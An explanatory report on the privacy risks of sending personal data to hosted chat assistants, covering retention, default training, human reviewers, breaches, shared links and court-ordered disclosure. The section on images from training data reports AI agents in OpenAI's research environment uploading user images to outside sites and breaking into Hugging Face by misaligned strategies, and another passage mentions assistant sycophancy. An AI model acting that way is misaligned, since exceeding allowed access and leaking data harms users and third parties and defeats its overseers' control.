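# Privacy risks of sending personal data to cloud-hosted chat assistants, and the limits of sanitisation, differential privacy and obfuscation

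## What people send to a hosted assistant, and who could see it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, write code and draft letters. The largest models behind them need more computing power than a phone or an office computer has, so companies run them in data centres. A hosted assistant is a chat assistant whose model runs on a company's servers. People reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). The provider is the company that runs the assistant and receives the text people send. Anyone who wants help with a contract or a medical letter has to send the provider that document, including any information it contains about other people.

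Suppose the head of a small business types this:

> I run a chain of dental clinics in Leeds with 40 staff. Maria Kowalska, 52, our only orthodontist, starts chemotherapy on 3 March. Draft a letter agreeing her reduced hours.

Maria Kowalska is fictional, but the request is an ordinary one.

### From the device to the model and back

When the manager presses enter, the app bundles the request with the earlier turns of the conversation and any attached files, encrypts the bundle and sends it over the internet. The encryption, usually the TLS protocol that also protects online banking, prevents the internet carrier and whoever runs the office Wi-Fi from reading the text. A machine at the edge of the provider's network, often a load balancer that spreads requests over many servers, decrypts the text and passes it to the provider's internal systems. Software there may add standing instructions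 or details that the assistant has saved about the user. The model breaks the text into short pieces, converts them into numbers and computes a reply, which is encrypted the same way and sent back to the manager. The provider usually keeps a copy of the exchange for a time that depends on the product and its settings.

Messaging services such as iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys, and the company cannot read the text it carries. A hosted assistant cannot simply copy this design, because the company's server has to work on the message. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's technical post about its cloud system for AI, says the hardware needs "unencrypted access to the user's request". The post also describes how readable text can be exposed in an ordinary data centre. A load balancer may log thousands of requests while engineers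 look for a fault, and an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may copy user data by accident. Apple was promoting its own alternative, so it had a reason to emphasise these weaknesses, but they exist in any design where the server decrypts requests and administrators can access the server.

Providers encrypt what they store. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its other products on outside cloud companies' infrastructure and encrypts data in transit and at rest. Encryption at rest protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not from an employee or program with permission to decrypt it. According to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was seriously considering stronger encryption, probably for temporary chats first, but had no timeline. OpenAI's long-term roadmap also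 includes client-side encryption, which would encrypt messages on the user's own device and is meant to keep even OpenAI's staff from reading them. That could protect the stored history, but the model would still need readable text when it writes a reply.

Some privacy features do not address this problem. The PIN lock that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2026 hides chosen conversations from the user's visible history and search, which helps against a colleague who picks up the manager's phone. Tronco (2026) reported in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that the lock does not change how the company stores these conversations or uses them for training.

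### Chats, API calls and instruction data

The manager's letter is a chat prompt, the most familiar kind of text that people send. A prompt can also include attachments, and a single spreadsheet may name more people than a user would type in a year. Prompts can draw on connected accounts too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a monitored Slack channel. Once a user sets up such a task, other people's messages can reach the provider without anyone pasting them in.

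API calls come from other companies' products. A firm that sells scheduling software to clinics might add a "draft a letter" button and pass each request to a provider. Two companies then receive the text, and the person who clicked the button may have heard of only one of them. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) does not cover content that the company processes for API customers, which is governed by separate customer agreements.

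A third category is instruction data, which consists of example requests, usually paired with the desired answers. A firm uploads it for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The dental chain could pair several hundred old staff letters with the requests that led to them and have the provider produce a model that writes in the house style. This upload would expose years of personnel files at once, rather than just the people in one conversation, and the provider would deliberately train a model on them.

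### Whom the text identifies

"Maria Kowalska" is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies a person by itself. Full names, passport numbers and email addresses are direct identifiers, although a common name may identify someone only alongside other details. Quasi-identifiers identify a person only in combination with others. In the manager's prompt, they include the age of 52, the job, the city, the size of the business and the date in March. Many people in Leeds are 52, but far fewer are the only orthodontist at a chain of dental clinics with 40 staff. Deleting the name from the prompt would leave that description intact.

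A sensitive attribute is a fact, such as Maria's chemotherapy, that could harm or embarrass a person if the wrong reader connected it with them. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A sensitive fact can also help identify someone. For example, a colleague who knows when Maria went on leave could recognise her from the start date of her treatment.

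According to its European policy, OpenAI collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, and logs the internet address of each request. Removing the mention of a chain of dental clinics from the prompt would therefore do little to hide the manager from the provider, which often knows its customer from the login and the bank card. With an API call, the provider's customer is the software firm, and the provider may know much less about the person at the keyboard. Maria, unlike the manager, has no account, accepted no terms, cannot delete the conversation and will probably never learn of it.

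Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, examined 200 ChatGPT conversations shared by users of a browser extension. They oversampled conversations in which software had detected many personal details, and confirmed identifying information in 106 of the 200. Users commonly disclosed details about friends, colleagues and clients when the task involved them. One pasted in correspondence about poor living conditions that included the names, email addresses and phone numbers of both sides. A lawyer supplied client information for an opening statement. Another user, who wanted help with patients' messages, first replaced every name with a placeholder.

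### Who could see it

Researchers who design privacy defences usually assume an honest-but-curious provider, which runs the service as promised but may try to learn what it can from the text it receives. This assumption is useful because researchers can make it without accusing any real provider of misconduct. A defence that works against this provider should also reduce what anyone can learn from the provider's copy of the text.

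Most processing inside OpenAI involves no human reader, but the company states that authorised staff and outside contractors may open consumer conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. The company logs this access and restricts it to people who need it. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

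OpenAI's European policy lists hosting, cloud, customer service, analytics and safety companies among the suppliers that may process personal data on its behalf. Under the same policy, the administrator of a business account can access its users' content, which employees may forget. If the manager used the dental chain's company account, its administrator could read about Maria's treatment.

People outside the service may also see users' conversations. Intruders may break in, and courts or police may demand records. When The New York Times sought users' conversations in a lawsuit, OpenAI warned that the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants would receive them. Giving the provider a copy can also weaken protection the data had elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported a warning about ChatGPT's link to Apple's Messages app: storing content from an encrypted conversation on another company's servers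 gives hackers, insiders and governments a second place to look for it, even though nobody has broken the encryption.

The last observer is a stranger who uses the same model later. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on one user's conversation could repeat a detail from it to someone else. This can happen only if the provider trains on the text, the model memorises it, and a later prompt draws it out.

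### What people disclose

Outside researchers rarely get access to a provider's records, so they study conversations that users have donated, traded or made public. *Trust No Bot* (2024), by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per internet address so that heavy users would not dominate, and ran a commercial Microsoft tool over them to detect personal information. It found some in more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already used a tool to remove it. It flagged a person's name in 48% of translation requests and in 16% of requests to edit code. The translation figure may be higher because people often paste in a whole letter or document to translate.

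*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in the 2026 proceedings of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium) reports a much lower number, with privacy risks in 8,131 of 100,342 conversations, or 8%. The conversations came from users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot who had published them through share links that search engines or web archives then picked up. The researchers used fixed patterns to detect items such as email addresses and phone numbers, then used a language model on their own machine to judge the rest in context. About three quarters of the findings were low-risk, while 2.6% were critical, a class that includes working passwords and identifiable health records. In long conversations, 60% of the findings came in the last quarter of the conversation. Users may grow more trusting as they go on, or they may not need to give specifics until late in the task.

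Much of the gap between 70% and 8% comes from what each team counted. The Microsoft detector counts organisations, dates and web addresses as well as people, and it sometimes mistook fragments of code for web addresses. It also cannot distinguish fictional people from real ones, and it flagged names in 89% of WildChat's story-writing requests. Mollaeefar and colleagues excluded public figures and well-known places, and did not treat religion, ethnicity, political opinion or sexual orientation as separate categories. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) shows how much a single instruction can affect the results. For real conversations, it extracted only what users revealed about themselves, because fictional characters would otherwise have inflated the results. That rule is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it would also exclude other people whom users mention, such as Maria Kowalska.

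The 8% is also too low. The researchers call it a lower bound, since people presumably publish their less private chats, and their check suggests that the software missed a good deal. Three specialists reviewed 200 conversations by hand and found private details in 31 of the 117 that the software had marked as clean. The sample was stratified, so that rate may not hold for the whole collection. If it did, roughly 31% of all the conversations would contain something private.

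Complete chat histories reflect everyday use more closely. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT. The model marked 34.5% as containing personal information. Work and education made up a quarter of the marked messages, followed by habits and state of mind. Personal identifiers accounted for only 2%. The 34.5% is a share of individual messages, so it is not directly comparable with the other two percentages, which count queries and whole conversations.

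Estimates of how often health information appears in conversations can vary widely with the sample and the definition used. Mollaeefar and colleagues recorded about three health findings per thousand published conversations. In WildChat, 4.1% of the sampled conversations touched on healthcare. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 conversations from donated ChatGPT histories, under a definition that included diet, exercise and sleep. They rated 3.6% of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. I would not average these figures. The donated histories are also biased, since people with the most to hide may have declined to take part.

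*From Awareness to Practice*, a survey of 267 US chatbot users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, found that people were strongly reluctant to share credit card and social security numbers, but more willing to share preferences and details of relationships. Caution about card numbers is justified, but the donated histories consist mostly of other material, namely the jobs, places and routines that serve as quasi-identifiers.

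Counts of personal information also leave out most trade secrets, which people send to hosted assistants too. In the spring of 2023, employees in Samsung's semiconductor business pasted confidential source code and the contents of an internal meeting into ChatGPT. Samsung soon barred staff from using such tools on company devices.

People and firms can alter text before sending it to an assistant. Sanitisation removes, masks or generalises revealing details, so that "Maria Kowalska, 52" might become "an employee in her fifties", but it offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy adds randomness, for instance by swapping words, and sets a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about the original. Obfuscation disguises the text, or sends numbers from inside the model instead, so that the provider can still compute a reply but has difficulty reading the request.

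## How providers keep, read and train on conversations

How much these defences matter depends partly on what the provider does with unaltered text. The rules vary between products and settings, and providers often rewrite the privacy policies and help pages that describe them. If the manager wrote the letter about Maria Kowalska's reduced hours in a temporary Gemini chat, Google would normally keep it for 72 hours. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, it would stay until the manager deleted it.

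### Storage and deletion

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account immediately, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days to erase it from its systems, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat does not start this 30-day period. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for longer to meet security or legal obligations, and the limit does not cover a copy it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Separating the chat from the account protects the manager, but the text may still identify Maria.

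ChatGPT can save an uploaded document in a separate part of the account called Library, where it stays even if the user deletes the chat. A manager who had attached a staff spreadsheet would have to delete the saved file as well.

Anthropic also allows itself 30 days to erase a deleted Claude conversation. But if users let the company train on their chats, it may keep those chats in de-identified form in its training systems for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period, according to Théodore Christakis in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law and regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

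Google deletes Gemini chats automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. Users can delete chats sooner, but this does not remove chats that human reviewers have already seen. Google keeps those for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, along with related details such as language, device type and location (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). If a reviewer had seen the letter about Maria, the manager could not remove that copy by clearing the history.

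All three companies offer a chat that stays out of the user's history. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety. Google keeps one for 72 hours so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its replies, and as a backup in case a system fails.

### Checks for abuse

Providers also look for misuse, such as fraud, even when a user has opted out of training. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. The scores record how the software classified the chat, so they reveal much less than the conversation.

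The software flags some harmless conversations by mistake, and Anthropic claims that reducing these errors is one benefit of training on users' chats. A conversation flagged by mistake would presumably be subject to the same two-year rule.

Google's human reviewers may read Gemini chats to protect the company, its users and the public. They may do this even when the user has chosen a temporary chat or turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves conversations and lets Google use them to improve its services.

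### Training by default

The broadest comparison of training policies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. They collected 28 documents, starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following its links, then opening a new account with each chatbot and adding the policies linked during sign-up and in the settings. They labelled each relevant passage by hand according to the practice it described, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, with others added for AI training. A second person checked each member's work.

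The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention training on chats, so the team relied on a notice in the company's Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep conversations to improve its services, including AI models. The study lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified" in its comparison table. The other five companies' documents are clearer, but a study of policies can only show what companies allow themselves to do, not how many conversations they use.

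The researchers also found it hard to assemble a full account of any one company's practices, and needed six documents for OpenAI alone. Only Microsoft said that it removes specific kinds of personal detail, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in their training data.

A few months earlier, Anthropic would have been an exception, because it trained on Claude conversations only if the user had opted in. It announced the change in August 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users on the Free, Pro and Max plans had until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users would choose during sign-up. Those who allowed training also accepted the five-year retention period,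 which applied to new chats and any old ones they resumed.

Anthropic described this change as giving users a choice, and it did ask all of them, whereas ChatGPT users have to find the switch in their settings. King and colleagues still count the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

Their main finding still held in 2026. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic has kept the five-year period. Christakis compared five providers, including two outside the Stanford sample (the makers of Grok and DeepSeek), and found that all five train on chats by default. King and colleagues had reported that Google offered no clear way to opt out, although their table credited it with one. Google's current notice is clearer, and states that turning off Keep Activity stops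 it from training on future chats.

An opt-out has different effects at each company, and some uses continue at all three.

| Company | What turning training off stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on new conversations; human access for improving models | Possible use of earlier conversations; training on any conversation the user rates; human access for abuse, support and legal matters |
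| Anthropic | Future training on both old and new chats | Use in training runs already in progress and in finished models; five-year storage of feedback; longer storage of flagged chats |
| Google | Training on future chats; human review of them for improvement | Human review for safety; use of feedback and the last 24 hours of chats sent with it; use of chats to create anonymised data |

Users can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. Suppose the manager has opted out, finds the draft letter too cold and clicks the thumbs-down button. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including the mention of chemotherapy, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Christakis found that at least two providers let a single feedback click override the opt-out without warning the user.

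When a user opts out of training by turning off Google's Keep Activity setting, Gemini generally stops saving chats, so the user cannot easily return to a half-finished document. ChatGPT users can opt out of training and still keep their history.

OpenAI says training on real conversations makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' problems. Anthropic says it improves coding, analysis and reasoning, as well as the detection of scams and abuse. These benefits are plausible, since invented test questions may not resemble what people actually ask, but they do not require training to be the default. King and colleagues point out that most people never change a default, and they criticise the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", for making refusal seem selfish. They recommend that companies ask permission before training on chats and filter personal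 information out of them by default.

Neither recommendation would give Maria a say, since only the account holder controls the setting.

### Human reviewers

Training often involves people as well as software. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Cox had seen real prompts and leaked documents about the programme, known internally as Project Lily. The documents showed contractors working to make the assistant less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with its users) and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

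The contractors do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. This makes hiding the username less protective, because a reviewer may learn quasi-identifiers that the user never typed into the conversation under review. If the manager had once asked ChatGPT about dental regulations in Leeds, the summary might reveal the trade and the city even if the letter mentioned neither.

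Before the text reaches a contractor, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited, and acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through.

A person who works with the prompts told Cox they did not think users knew about the reviewers. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it informs users, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared. King and colleagues had already found human review for training in OpenAI's documents from 2025, so the practice was not entirely secret. Still, few people are likely to look for a help page before entering a prompt. Of the five assistants in Christakis's comparison, only Gemini has a prominent warning in its interface, telling users not to enter anything they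 would not want a reviewer to see.

European law may require more notice than a help page gives. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, and that this duty depends on what the company itself knows about them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its contractors cannot identify users. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

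Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does so to improve its models. It says it reviews conversations only from users who have the relevant setting on, and removes account identifiers first. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, who judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones.

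Removing the account name does not make a conversation anonymous. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the material the workers shared.

### Advertising

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. Christakis reports that ad personalisation is on by default and that, if the user has also left memory on, the system uses past chats and stored memories to choose ads.

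OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. It can still personalise ads by matching them to users itself. Someone who has been discussing a house move might see an ad from a removal firm that never received the conversation. A provider that promises not to sell data can also still share it with its suppliers. Christakis accepts that contracts and data protection law usually restrict what these suppliers may do with the text, but he objects that users cannot find out which of them can read it, or for how long.

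Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes. Anthropic has advertised Claude as ad-free. Both companies could revise these policies, and years of stored conversations would be valuable to an advertising business. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* includes a hypothetical example from Jennifer King, the Stanford study's lead author. A user asks for low-sugar recipes, the company's software classes that person as having a health problem, and ads for medication follow. The study did not document such a case.

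### Business accounts and the API

Business products come with different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare accounts, or on text sent through its API. Customers can choose to share data, for example by submitting feedback. If the dental chain uploaded its old staff letters to fine-tune a model in its own style, OpenAI would not use them to improve its general models unless the account's owner turned on sharing. Anthropic's move to five-year retention also excluded its commercial services.

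King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which businesses get by default a protection that consumers must ask for. It also creates a risk for employers, because an employee who pastes a client's file into a personal ChatGPT account does so under consumer terms, even if the employer provides a business account.

A provider that promises not to train on text may still store it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company automatically deletes API requests and replies within 30 days unless it needs them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Business products that let employees return to earlier conversations have to store them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the customer's retention policy can determine when chats and saved files are deleted.

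Some API customers negotiate a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider promises not to store requests and replies after processing them. This removes most of what an intruder or a curious employee could find later, but the customer still has to trust the provider to discard the text. The agreement also binds only the provider. If the manager used the "draft a letter" button in the clinic's scheduling software, the software firm could keep its own copy of the request, even if it had such an agreement with the company that runs the model.

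### A proposed "Sealed Mode"

Consumers have no equivalent of these agreements, although they often discuss subjects they would expect a doctor or lawyer to keep confidential. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, which Christakis cites, 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information.

Christakis proposes that providers add a Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled space for sensitive conversations, starting with health and wellbeing. The provider would not train on these conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions defined in advance. It would show no ads there and would not use the content to choose ads elsewhere. It would delete conversations quickly by default, and staff could open one only in exceptional cases that met set criteria. A log that nobody could alter would record each access, and independent reviewers would inspect the arrangements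 periodically.

An opt-out mainly restricts training, whereas Sealed Mode would also limit storage, advertising and routine human access. Unlike a temporary chat, it would let the assistant keep a separate memory for sealed chats, so someone with a long illness would not have to repeat their medical history in each conversation. The user could inspect and delete this memory, and nothing in it would pass into the assistant's ordinary memory.

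The proposal would work best for people who know they are discussing something sensitive. The manager in Leeds would probably see the request as a staff letter and write it in an ordinary chat, even though it reveals that Maria has cancer. Unless the provider detected such requests and moved them automatically, much of the health information people disclose about others would remain outside the sealed space.

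Users would also need a way to verify that Sealed Mode protected their conversations as promised. Christakis observes that today's protections are largely promises that providers can revise. He lists several ways to oversee Sealed Mode, from a company's own declaration to certification or a seal from a data protection authority, and argues that some form of independent verification is essential. He also argues that providers could enforce much of Sealed Mode technically, citing Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which use hardware and encryption to restrict what the operator can see. Without such enforcement, the provider would still receive readable text, and users would still depend on its promises, though stricter ones than today's.

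## How stored conversations reach outsiders

A provider can follow its privacy policy fully and still lose control of the text it stores. A programming error may show one user's conversations to another, and a court may order the company to hand them over. Whether deleting names before sending helps depends mostly on how much the eventual reader already knows.

### Software flaws

On 18 October 2026, researchers at the security firm Parameter told OpenAI that they could read someone's private ChatGPT conversations by getting that person to open a link to an ordinary shared chat. ChatGPT can display code from a chat as a small working web page, which it isolates from the rest of the site. But another feature on the same page accepted messages without checking who had sent them, and the researchers used it to run their own code with the victim's login. In their test, the code listed the victim's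 recent conversations, opened one the victim had never shared and sent part of it to an outside server, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). In *Do the Math*, Parameter's own account, Goyal (2026) adds that an attacker could have read files and changed the victim's account.

OpenAI placed the flaw in its most serious category and fixed it within eight days. It paid the researchers $5,000, as InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reported. They had tested the attack only on their own accounts and reported no real-world use. That is mildly reassuring, but Parameter could not know whether someone else had found the flaw first.

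If the manager in Leeds had opened such a link on a public forum, the attacker who posted it would have learned little from a letter without Maria Kowalska's name. But an attacker who targeted the manager by email would know which company employed "our only orthodontist". Deleting the conversation beforehand would have been a better precaution than removing her name.

An older bug exposed conversations without any attacker. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. The company traced the problem to an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the requested data could stay in a shared connection and go to the next user. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to someone else. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers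 active during a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards.

OpenAI said it believed that very few users' data had reached another person. ChatGPT bases a chat's title on its content, so leaving Maria's name out of the prompt would probably have kept it out of the title. It would not have protected the manager's billing details, which came from the subscription.

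Conversations can also leak through the tools an assistant uses. Check Point Research found a hidden outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured by a third party, could have used the channel to collect users' data without their knowledge.

### Storage at intermediaries

302.ai resells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews reported that anyone on the internet could open one of the company's storage areas on Microsoft's cloud. The storage area held 17.6 million files, mostly images, video and audio, but also more than 144,000 chat logs. Some of the logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Another 26,000 compressed files held material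 such as conversation summaries and attached documents.

Cybernews thought 302.ai had probably left the storage open by accident. Its researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied the data, which went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The exposure did not involve a breach at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other model developer.

Some of the logs came from a customer support chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls. Its customers knew they were writing to the manufacturer, but they may never have heard of 302.ai. Removing names and addresses from these logs would have made them much less useful to a stranger. But customers could not always have left these details out, because a support agent may need an address to trace a delivery.

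A test by the security firm Dragos produced stronger evidence of misuse. From July to November 2026, the researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a different fake secret, such as a password, a web address or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. The team sent each secret only once, to one provider, and controlled the systems on which anyone would try to use it, so any attempt would reveal which service had leaked the secret (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*).

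Third parties opened the web addresses and tried the Amazon keys, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos concluded that intruders had breached three providers without the companies noticing. It also found that resellers were logging prompts and that some services ignored customers' privacy settings.

The experiment detects misuse directly, whereas most breach reports rely on inferences from incomplete records. But it detects only misuse of the planted secrets, not copying or reading a prompt, so it probably understates how many outsiders saw the text. Removing names would have made no difference to these leaks, because the valuable part of each prompt was the secret. A filter that recognised passwords and access keys would have helped.

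### Shared links in search results

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by creating a web link to it. In the summer of 2025, people found thousands of these conversations through Google and other search engines. BeyondMachines notes that users generally assumed only someone with the link could find the page. Shortly afterwards, 404 Media reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

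Search engines indexed the chats without anyone breaking into ChatGPT. They could index a chat only if the user had ticked a box to make it "discoverable", and the text beside the box explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. *ChatGPT Leaks* (Dissent, 2025) quotes a report suggesting that some users had not fully understood this. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to", in a statement quoted in The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*.

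OpenAI withdrew the option and asked search engines to remove the pages, but it could not recall copies that others had already made, such as those in the web archives that Mollaeefar and colleagues used. Nobody can establish how many people read a public page or what they did with it, so a lack of proven misuse is weak evidence that none occurred.

The problem recurred at another company a year later. In July 2026, shared Claude conversations containing access keys, cryptocurrency wallet details and CVs appeared in search results (International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026)).

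Of these cases, removing names would have helped most with accidental publication, because the typical reader is a stranger with no account records and no particular interest in Leeds. If the manager had shared the draft letter and a search engine had indexed it, a search for "Maria Kowalska" would have led straight to her diagnosis. Without the name, a stranger would have had to come across the page and work out whom it described, though a colleague could still have recognised her easily.

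### Images from training data

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites in 53 cases. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks, often using websites and other software. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), these agents were running in OpenAI's research environment and sent out training and evaluation data while using outside services. OpenAI published the disclosure on *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it had set up after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On that page, OpenAI attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

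No model had to memorise anything for this leak to happen, because the agents had access to the images themselves and uploaded them.

OpenAI had already tried to anonymise the data. Before training, it removes account details and runs the data through a version of its Privacy Filter. The company also said it could not link the posted images to user accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). This protects users from being traced through OpenAI's records, but presumably also prevents the company from warning them.

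Removing names again would have added little protection, because a face, a house or a uniform can identify someone in a photograph that contains no text. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details might remain after the anonymisation and leak while a model was working (The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*). OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

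Most reports describe 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says the figure could mean 53 users, each with several files. The links were not publicly listed, which made the images harder to find. None of these reports describes anyone misusing the images. By late September, OpenAI had persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of them, but not all.

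*OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. Opting out would have protected them. Sharing is on by default for personal accounts, so some of these users may never have made a decision about it.

### Court orders

A court can require a provider to disclose conversations even if the provider's security works perfectly. The best-known example is the copyright litigation that The New York Times began against OpenAI in December 2023, which now also includes other news organisations and authors. The plaintiffs wanted conversation records as evidence of how ChatGPT used their work.

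In the first order, in May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The Keyword reported that summer that the company was keeping a record of chats even if users deleted them, except on ChatGPT Enterprise and the educational version. A conversation deleted in June would therefore have disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for the lawsuit. The general obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

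The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the next dispute, which was over what the plaintiffs could see. In July 2025, the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, after removing identifying details with its own software, and the plaintiffs accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million logs and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, arguing that this would better protect users. The plaintiffs objected, and on 7 November Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million logs.

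District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had properly weighed users' privacy and that three measures protected it sufficiently: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting how the parties may use the material under a protective order. OpenAI had argued that the court should choose the least burdensome way to produce the evidence, but Stein found no legal authority that required this.

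He also agreed that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They might help OpenAI show how people normally used ChatGPT.

OpenAI cited an earlier case in which a court had given stronger protection to secretly recorded phone calls. Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep it. This reasoning is persuasive for the person who typed the prompt, but it applies poorly to people like Maria, who gave OpenAI nothing and had nobody in court to represent their interests.

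Sampling reduced the risk to any one conversation, because twenty million logs out of at least ten billion is no more than one in 500. For conversations in the sample, the remaining protection came from OpenAI's software and the protective order. The National Law Review advises organisations to treat the removal of identifying details as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee. Users who had removed names themselves would have been safer if the software missed a name, but the lawyers would still have received the rest of the conversation.

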